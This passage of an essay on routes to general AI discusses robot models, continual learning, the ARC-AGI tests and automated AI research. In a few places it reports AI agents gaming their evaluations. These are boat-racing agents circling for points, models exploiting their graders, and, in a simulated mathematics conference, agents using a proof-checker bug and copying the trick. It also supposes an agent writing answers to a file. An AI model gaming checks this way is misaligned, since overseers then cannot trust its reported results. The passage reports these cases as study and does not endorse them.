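| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra's first place depended on how many tasks needed knowledge and how many needed dexterity. A few more tasks like the one with the tubes would have put another model first.

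Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine whether Astra failed because it lacked physical knowledge or because of its cameras and controls. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) have since tested much of this in *JustRUA* by changing only the software around Astra. With the new software, Astra kept every earlier image, stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds to look again, received depth estimates, and could run code to calculate positions. Its score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, on a smaller set of trials covering the same tasks. On precision tasks it rose from 12.7 to 29.1, about level with the best specialized models. So a large part of Astra's poor performance came from the way people had connected it to the robot.

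The depth estimates cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in a set of 42 trials, even though another model had calculated them from ordinary camera images and was off by tens of centimeters. The images therefore already contained useful information about depth that Astra had failed to extract or use. That supports LeCun's view that such models have a poor grasp of space. But a simple tool made up for much of the problem, so the weakness seems less serious than one would expect if the whole approach were a dead end.

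At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers thought the best path to robots ran through video models like Sora, which must capture how the physical world works to produce realistic images. The company seems to have changed its view by November, when it folded its separate robotics team into its main research and product groups because general models such as Astra worked directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). OpenAI was also cutting costs at the time, so the decision is weaker evidence than the test results.

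### Moravec's paradox and the argument for a body

Astra's mix of strengths and weaknesses fits what is now called Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these skills, which feel effortless because so much of the brain works on them unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought we find it hard mainly because we haven't had long to get good at it.

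The paradox concerns what is difficult to build and doesn't imply that a machine needs a body to think. Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made that stronger claim in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), arguing that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and motors. He also noted that evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that could move around and react, but only a short time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an organism can cope with its surroundings.

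Brooks's robots had no central map or plan. They ran several simple behaviors at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and a higher behavior could override a lower one. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model", because a robot that keeps looking always has up-to-date information. He therefore wanted AI to have a body but thought a detailed world model would get in the way. LeCun's plan is nearly the opposite, since it starts by learning a world model from video.

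Evolution is a weak guide to what engineers will find easy, because it was not directed toward reasoning and was under no pressure to produce it quickly. The record since 1990 supports Moravec better than Brooks. Machines learned to write essays and programs long before they could tidy a room, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. But if Brooks was right that reasoning depends on grounding, they shouldn't have been able to reason well before they could handle the physical world. A defender of Brooks can reply that language models get their grounding from text written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean that a machine can get at least some of the benefit of grounding from text.

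The case for embodiment now relies more on what a system can't learn by watching than on evolution. A video shows a hand holding a wet glass but not how hard the fingers press. Someone who only watches also has trouble telling cause from coincidence, which they could test by pushing the glass. Eric Xing, the founder of the institute behind PAN 2, compares learning physical skills from text to learning to swim from theory.

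Driving is a popular example of how little experience people need to learn a skill. Transformer's reporter passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles of road and billions more in simulation. But this is poor evidence for embodiment, because a Waymo car also has sensors and motors and still learns far less from each mile, so a body alone is not enough to make learning that fast. The learner driver had also spent more than a decade finding out how objects and people move.

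### Robots outside their training conditions

Robots trained on physical experience are starting to generalize, up to a point, as we would expect if a body were the key to general intelligence. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had never trained. Its humanoid robots completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behavior, the same setup completed 9%. The robots had practiced these tasks elsewhere, so the trials did not test whether they could generalize to new chores.

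That comparison helps separate the two claims, because the jump from 9% to 56% came from data about human behavior. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from bodies other than the robot's own. Someone has to act in the physical world to produce such data, and several startups pay people to wear head cameras while they cook and do laundry.

Skills can also carry over to different hardware. Physical Intelligence's model learned to fold clothes on small hobby-grade arms and then folded them on two large industrial arms. Its training on the industrial arms had covered other tasks but no folding, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). When Generalist, another startup, told its GEN-1.5 model to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, the model removed the paper first without being told to.

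Customers still can't count on robots to handle new tasks and conditions on their own. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's latest models as a service in which users upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model for each application. 1X plans to deliver a home robot with basic autonomy that a remote expert can supervise during unfamiliar tasks. Small changes in a robot's surroundings can also make it fail. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface but tripped on a thick, high-friction carpet.

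General models handle new instructions better than specialized ones but are far too slow. In an NVIDIA simulation, a version of Astra that worked in long sessions succeeded at 74.8% of tasks, while the best specialized model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%. Each success cost about $36.40, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). A simpler version succeeded at 66.3% for under $2 each, but took more than 18 seconds per decision, while specialized models need only milliseconds. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a 30-second run of simulated walking that took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each. The calls took almost three hours in total, and the researchers had to keep pausing the physics simulation during that time.

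Better software can make up some of the lost time. The testing company Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. After Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still very slow for this task.

The hardest part of controlling a humanoid robot seems to be using its hands. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine general models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they got only five dishes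 into the rack. When a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

### Intelligence without a body

These failures matter a great deal for household robots. It is less clear that they matter for general intelligence, because language models have done original work without bodies. Anthropic's safety-research agents and AlphaEvolve learned by acting and seeing what happened, as supporters of embodiment recommend, but they acted on programs and experiments inside a computer. Most of what an AI researcher needs to act on is also inside a computer, which is not true of chemistry or biology.

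Human development also counts against a strict version of the claim. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, never walk or even crawl, yet they typically develop normal intelligence. This suggests that a mind needs much less physical activity of its own than the argument for embodiment usually implies. It doesn't show that a mind could do without physical experience altogether, because these children can still feel, see and ask others to move things for them, and they are born with brains that evolved to control bodies.

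The last reply is that what counts against Astra depends on the definition of general intelligence. The Hendrycks definition covers vision but not motor skills, so Astra's trouble with depth would count and the empty washing machine would not. The definition Hassabis used at Davos included working robots, so both would count, as would the 18 seconds Astra needs for each decision, however good the decision is.

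## Learning after training and coping with the unfamiliar

Hassabis thinks current AI falls short of general intelligence even at purely digital work. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him as saying continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and lists better memory and more efficient use of what a model can read at once among the other improvements needed. In February 2026, Hassabis also mentioned weak long-term planning and surprising errors on simple tasks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that by April his list of shortcomings had become continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency.

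He isn't sure that fixing these problems requires a breakthrough. Transformer quotes him as giving a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Otherwise, he thinks existing techniques might be enough, with some innovation.

### Why a trained model stops learning

A released model's weights usually stay fixed, so the model keeps what it learns in a conversation only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's instructions, documents, results from tools and the model's own reasoning. A model can learn a lot this way. For example, a user can teach it an invented card game and then play against it.

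Several leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so someone who listens for eight hours hears 72,000 words, or about 96,000 tokens. A million tokens would hold about ten such days of speech, without any pictures. Longer windows also require much more computation, because in the standard design the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Even with a large window, assistants can lose track of important details.

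A model could keep learning by training on what it encounters, but new training can damage old skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this "catastrophic interference" in 1989. They trained a small neural network on sums involving 1, then on sums involving 2, and the second round of training erased most of what it had learned in the first.

A network with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it computes

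y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the input (x₁, x₂). With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right output for both inputs, but training didn't find them because it used only the new example. In a language model, each of billions of weights may contribute to many skills, so training on tax law can worsen a skill that seems unrelated.

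### Training again without forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on both examples leads to weights of 3 and −1. The developer has to decide how much old material to include, a trade-off that *Replay on Demand* (2026) studies in continued pretraining. A company that downloaded someone else's model often doesn't have the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines replay material that the model generates itself.

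Another method, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the weights that old skills depend on. Training minimizes

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new material, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method needs no old examples during the new training, but it can be a poor compromise. In the two-weight network it merely stops w₁ somewhere between 1 and 3, so both answers end up partly wrong.

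Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. With the popular LoRA method, a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights might need only 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Removing the add-on restores the old model exactly. But a developer who trains a new add-on for every lesson has to decide which ones to use.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples. The titles of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) state opposite positions.

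Models can at least absorb new facts fairly well. In November 2026, Inc. Russia described Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model turns new information into news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers to train another. The researchers invented elections, disasters and sports results for the years 2030 to 2035, so no model could have seen the answers before. After training with Synapse, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was especially clear on questions that required connecting several events. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of a made-up hurricane, looking the answer up in a database still worked better. The researchers haven't tested whether Synapse can keep a model up to date with real news.

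Models are also starting to help update themselves and other models. The Rio Times mentions SEAL, a 2025 system in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. It also mentions a November 2026 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from such a small edit probably means that the small model already had much of the mathematical ability and the edit helped it use that ability.

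Each of these is a single update with a goal that someone chose. An employee, by contrast, learns from thousands of small events over several years and mostly decides alone which are worth remembering.

### Learning on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel focused on this difference in his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own work, such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. The results were often decent, but he had no good way to improve the models through feedback. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and that an AI that can't do this won't replace most workers, however capable it is at the start.

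He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. No student would learn to play if the teacher responded to a bad attempt by sending the student away and writing better instructions for the next one.

One reply is that an agent can write the instructions itself, by recording each correction in a file and reading the file before the next job. This is often enough for a lesson like "this client wants prices in euros". Patel expected such notes to work less well outside programming, because much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to put into words. Even in programming, he had seen Claude Code undo an improvement after it summarized a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

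Frequent retraining might supply what the notes miss. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-employee startup, connects an openly available model to a customer's work software, collects feedback on its performance and retrains it automatically. Customers use it to teach models to analyze contracts and value companies. This is close to what Patel thought was missing, although the model improves with each round of training rather than each correction. If a company retrains monthly, a mistake that someone corrects on the 2nd can recur until the end of the month unless the model also keeps notes.

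A model could reasonably combine notes for quick lessons with retraining for slow ones. James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995 that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbing them gradually. But a company using this combination needs its own version of the model and has to retest it after each update in case an old skill has deteriorated.

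Nobody has yet shown that this would let AI replace most workers. The podcast host Robert Wiblin argued in July 2026 that the gap between clean tasks and messy real work was one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He discussed experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Such a manager needs to remember which supplier delivers late, and training data from before the job could not have included that.

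If someone solves continual learning, the effects could be larger than Patel's comparison with employees suggests, as he pointed out. Copies of one model could work in thousands of offices and pool what they learn, which human workers can't do.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Patel wanted models that learn their jobs. David Silver and Richard Sutton wanted experience to become the main source of AI's knowledge. Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former student, led that research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

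1. Models have learned mostly from human data, and developers are running out of good new data of that kind.
2. Imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but important discoveries lie beyond what people already know.
3. A system that acts and observes the results produces its own data, and the data get better as the system does.
4. AI should therefore learn from long streams of experience, with rewards that come from the world and not from a person's opinion of its answer.

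A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice helped. A person grading the advice in advance can only judge whether it sounds good. Silver and Sutton also doubt that AI should copy human reasoning. A system trained to think like the experts of 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newton's terms. It would need to test its ideas against the world to get further.

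Their evidence includes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It's a good example of experience producing far more data than people could. But because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it is better evidence for adding experience to human data than for replacing human data with experience.

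In April 2026, Silver raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a startup that aims to build AI that learns without imitating any human data. Its approach is modeled on AlphaZero, his 2017 program, which beat the chess engine Stockfish without studying human games. The company has no product yet.

Chess has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can play millions of games. Few jobs have any of these. If the reward for a business decision arrives a year later, an agent gets feedback only once a year and still has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward. Rewards can also be misleading. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents learned to steer boats in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

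The leading companies have followed part of Silver and Sutton's advice by adding much more reinforcement learning to models that first learn from human text. Transformer notes that most of what these models know still comes from the text. They also still struggle in open-ended situations where it is hard to decide what to reward.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

A system that learns from experience may still need far too much of it. By a common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words before the teenage years. The 20 trillion tokens in LeCun's comparison are about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. Evolution prepared us to recognize faces, for example, but not to predict how a protein folds.

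Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills takes this preparation into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he weighs a system's skill against its built-in knowledge and its experience, and gives more credit the further it has to generalize. Without some technical weighting, his formula amounts to

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

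Suppose two people with the same background become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand. By Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent.

His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this with puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

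The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human reference needed 10 gets only 25%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players.

People solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1%. Opus 4.6 got 97.1% on one known game using software that people had written for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, though scores then rose very quickly.

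| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March | 0.26% | — |
| GPT-5.5, May | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In that test's public competition, where entries must run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

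These results overturned some confident judgments within months. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8% score "scandalous". ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. But in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but it fairly represents ordinary people. By ARC Prize's measure, the best models now learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do.

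### What the games say about memory

The gap between the two columns is also good evidence about external memory. The weights stay fixed in both setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material when the conversation gets long.

With the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. When it kept its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore helped more than reasoning longer about each move.

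OpenAI had pointed out this problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted that general settings available to every customer were fair. That seems right, since human players also remember their earlier thinking. The 7.8% and 38.3% in the table differ by almost a factor of five, rather than the factor of three OpenAI reported, so they may not come from exactly the same test.

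Supporters of external memory can therefore point to a large gain from a change in software alone. But the games test learning within one session. Astra has to work out how a game's moving patrols behave and use that a few levels later, and it doesn't need to remember anything after the session ends. A system could score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 without the years-long memory that Patel's employee needs.

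### Familiar puzzles and uneven skills

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles run by Guanghan Ning, Anthropic's Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same kind of game, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

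Ning's results are from July and concern a model that scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, so they can't explain the scores since September. Aguilera Briones objects that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure talent for that class and not general intelligence, an objection that applies to any score, however high. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so skill at one kind of ARC puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

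These tests suggest that some of the inconsistency Hassabis complains about can come from the software around a model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem about networks, but it couldn't get past the first level of one ARC game in the official setup. It solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

That doesn't explain all the errors, and even rare ones matter in long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it finishes with none left uncorrected about 90% of the time. People make mistakes too, and they rely heavily on catching them. Better self-checking might therefore help as much as better reasoning.

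### New mathematics and the claim that models only recall

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net. More data makes the net denser but leaves holes, and a model with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored. Cao wants to add a symbolic system whose concepts can change after training.

Mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this view, that models only recall their training data. In December, the Russian news site Nakanune.ru reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had proved, with minimal human help, that any three-dimensional convex body can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself. Hugo Hadwiger had posed the general problem in 1957, and a second Gemini system translated the new proof into the computer-checked language Lean. Claude proved a 1979 conjecture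 by Leslie Valiant that is central to algebraic complexity theory. A few weeks earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had settled the Riemann hypothesis. The models could not have recalled these proofs from training data, because nobody had found them before.

The proofs may well recombine known techniques, as Cao could argue, but so do most proofs by people, and it is hard to say what would then count as evidence of a truly new idea. The same objection applies to his own company's example, a strong, light sheet that its system modeled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades.

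Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, objects more narrowly that AI solves problems that people pose but has not yet shown that it can formulate its own scientific problems. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, is supposed to measure a similar "invention gap", according to Faisal.

Making a discovery and learning from it are also separate abilities. A mathematician who spends months on a proof gains a better sense of which approaches work and uses it on the next problem. A model with fixed weights can prove a theorem that people had failed to prove for decades and retain nothing from the work in its next conversation.

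## Whether automated researchers could supply what is missing

Supporters of research automation can argue that if Claude can prove a conjecture that had stood since 1979, a company could also ask it to work out how models might keep learning, or to work on world models, robot hands or anything else that current AI lacks. Richard Socher, who runs the search company You.com, was founding a startup on this idea in January 2026. He summarized it as "AI is code, and AI can code", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

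If he is right, automated research absorbs the direct route, which becomes one more project for the AI researchers. The argument needs four premises:

1. Research can find whatever general intelligence needs and current models lack.
2. AI can do this research before it has the missing ability itself.
3. AI does enough of the work to make the search much faster.
4. Companies use AI for this search as well as for improving the kind of model they already sell.

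The weaker version of this claim, that AI can speed up human researchers, is hard to dispute. Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to solve continual learning. If AI assistants make their research 1.5 times as fast, they need six years and eight months. But people still make the discovery, so the direct route is shorter but remains separate from the automation route. In the stronger version, AI has to do the research itself, including coming up with the idea.

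### Whether research can find it at all

The human brain is a good reason to accept the first premise, since it shows that a physical system can have all the abilities in question. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from AGI to superintelligence, describes a reason for doubt that its co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words and symbols. They may be able to recombine these concepts but not form new ones from raw data, a limit the report calls the "abstraction barrier". The report gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity.

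Nobody in the 17th century could have done that either, and people needed a long series of experiments to get there. An automated AI lab could also run experiments. Because it studies how AI systems learn, it can train one, change something and measure the result inside a data center. The barrier should therefore matter less for continual learning than for physics. But Lerchner makes the stronger claim that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world. If so, no number of digital experiments would be enough, but the report treats this as a hypothesis.

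### Doing research without the missing ability

If research taste depends on continual learning, AI would need continual learning in order to discover how to build it. An engineer can build a juggling robot without being able to juggle, but researchers seem to use continual learning in their work. The newsletter Understanding AI describes it as including the ability to form new hunches about new patterns, and a seasoned researcher's hunches come from years of ideas that failed.

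People could break that circle by supplying the hunches, or a lab could do so by training each new model on the previous model's failures. Evolution also produced general intelligence without research taste, by trying variants and keeping those that survived. But it took billions of years, and it always had a test of whether a variant worked.

Automated researchers often lack such a test. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), training a model on its own output works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades elsewhere. Models that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader, and automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more optimistic about AI's research skills, citing progress in replicating published results, combining known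 techniques to solve technical problems and optimizing AI systems. These tasks usually start from a goal that someone else has set.

Even a strict test can fail when many agents are trying to pass it. *From AGI to ASI* describes a simulated mathematics conference where agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. A lab that scored continual learning by how many facts a model remembers after a month would run the same risk, since an agent could write the answers to a file instead of learning them.

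*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about what researchers expected. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed and were interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes good at coding, then works more independently and eventually does research.

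Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because models can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

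Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One researcher who had left one of these companies said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Skeptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

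Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this reflects how dangerous they think it would be more than when they expect it. The sample wasn't random, and six out of seven people invited did not take part. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers into them. The interviews are therefore more useful as a record of the arguments than as a poll. They also predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, which might have changed some minds about whether AI can have ideas. The proofs don't settle whether it can have them in AI research, where models did badly in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method.

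### Continual learning and robot hands in an automated lab

Suppose AI can do the research after all, and a company sets up a fully automated lab. The lab thinks and writes code 100 times as fast as the company's human researchers did, and it chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many. It works first on continual learning and then on robot dexterity. The numbers of days in this table are invented.

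| What the project waits for | Continual learning: people | Continual learning: AI | Robot dexterity: people | Robot dexterity: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas, code and analysis | 300 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Small experiments on chips | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A large training run | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Trials in the real world | 60 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Total days | 550 | 203 | 890 | 543 |

The lab solves continual learning 2.7 times as fast as people would and robot dexterity 1.6 times as fast. In both projects, ideas and code take only three days.

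To study continual learning, the lab needs a test in which early lessons matter much later, and it could build one by simulating an office job. If eight hours of speech is about 96,000 tokens, a working year of 250 days is 24 million. A model that processes 100 tokens a second would finish that in less than three days. Because simulated experience can run so much faster than real life, the lab can try hundreds of learning methods on small models if it has enough chips.

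A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the lab still has to test it in a large training run. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that this step would take much less time than it did in the past. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. Any leading lab willing to commit to a new method could quickly train a large model with it. That seems right for one or two attempts, but if the first three large runs fail, the lab in the table has lost nine months, however fast its researchers think.

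The last step is to put the model to work in real offices. A simulated office contains only the surprises its designers thought of, and nobody can find out in a week whether a model still remembers a client's preferences after two months.

Continual learning may turn out to be easier to achieve than this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that it is a major bottleneck. Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes and long context windows will become a fairly useful substitute over 2026 and 2027. Models differ in how well they use such notes. The essay describes a test in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note in its memory about an apple,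 while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. A lab could probably train a model to ignore irrelevant notes without any new idea about learning.

Work on robot dexterity also starts with code. People greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's results on simulated robot tasks by changing only the software around it. An automated lab should be good at finding more improvements of this kind, because the simulator scores each attempt. Getting a robot to hold a real wet glass is harder. The simulator must accurately model friction and how much the fingertips give, and the lab can check this only by testing real robot hands on real glasses.

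More robots would shorten some of that wait. The RoboJEPA models learned from 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, which a thousand robots could record in one seven-hour shift. If the lab bought enough robots to cut its 400 days of trials to 100, the project would take 243 days. But people with the same robots could finish in 590 days, so automated research would still make the project only about 2.4 times as fast.

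Other delays can't be shortened this way. If the hand turns out to need better touch sensors, AI can design them in an hour, but a factory has to make them, and someone has to test how long they last. *From AGI to ASI* describes a similar limit on scientific discovery, which it calls the "embodied bottleneck". AI may propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but experiments can go only as fast as the reactions and machines they depend on. Under a definition of AGI that leaves out motor skills, the lab could skip the dexterity project.

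### Whether companies would look for something new

Both projects depend on the company wanting to pursue them. Alexander thinks leading labs won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling up language models keeps improving them. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try proposals they already have, and then progress at about the old rate. This is plausible if one of those proposals works. If the missing idea isn't among them, the labs will have spent the years of progress improving language models instead of looking for it.

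Automation could lead companies to take more risks in research. A lab with a million AI researchers could put ten thousand of them on an unfashionable idea with little loss to its other work. But chips for the experiments would still be scarce, and managers would have to take them from a product that earns money.

### Google DeepMind's four pathways

*From AGI to ASI* treats the search for new methods and the automation of research as complementary. It describes four pathways to superintelligence: larger models with more data and computing power, new algorithms, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and recursive improvement. Progress on one can speed up the others. For example, a more efficient algorithm can let the same chips run more automated researchers.

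The report starts from AGI, so it doesn't directly address how to get there. But it suggests that if today's neural networks turn out to be insufficient for AGI, even systems well short of AGI may speed up the search for an alternative. This is the weaker form of the absorption argument, because it doesn't require AI to make the discovery alone.

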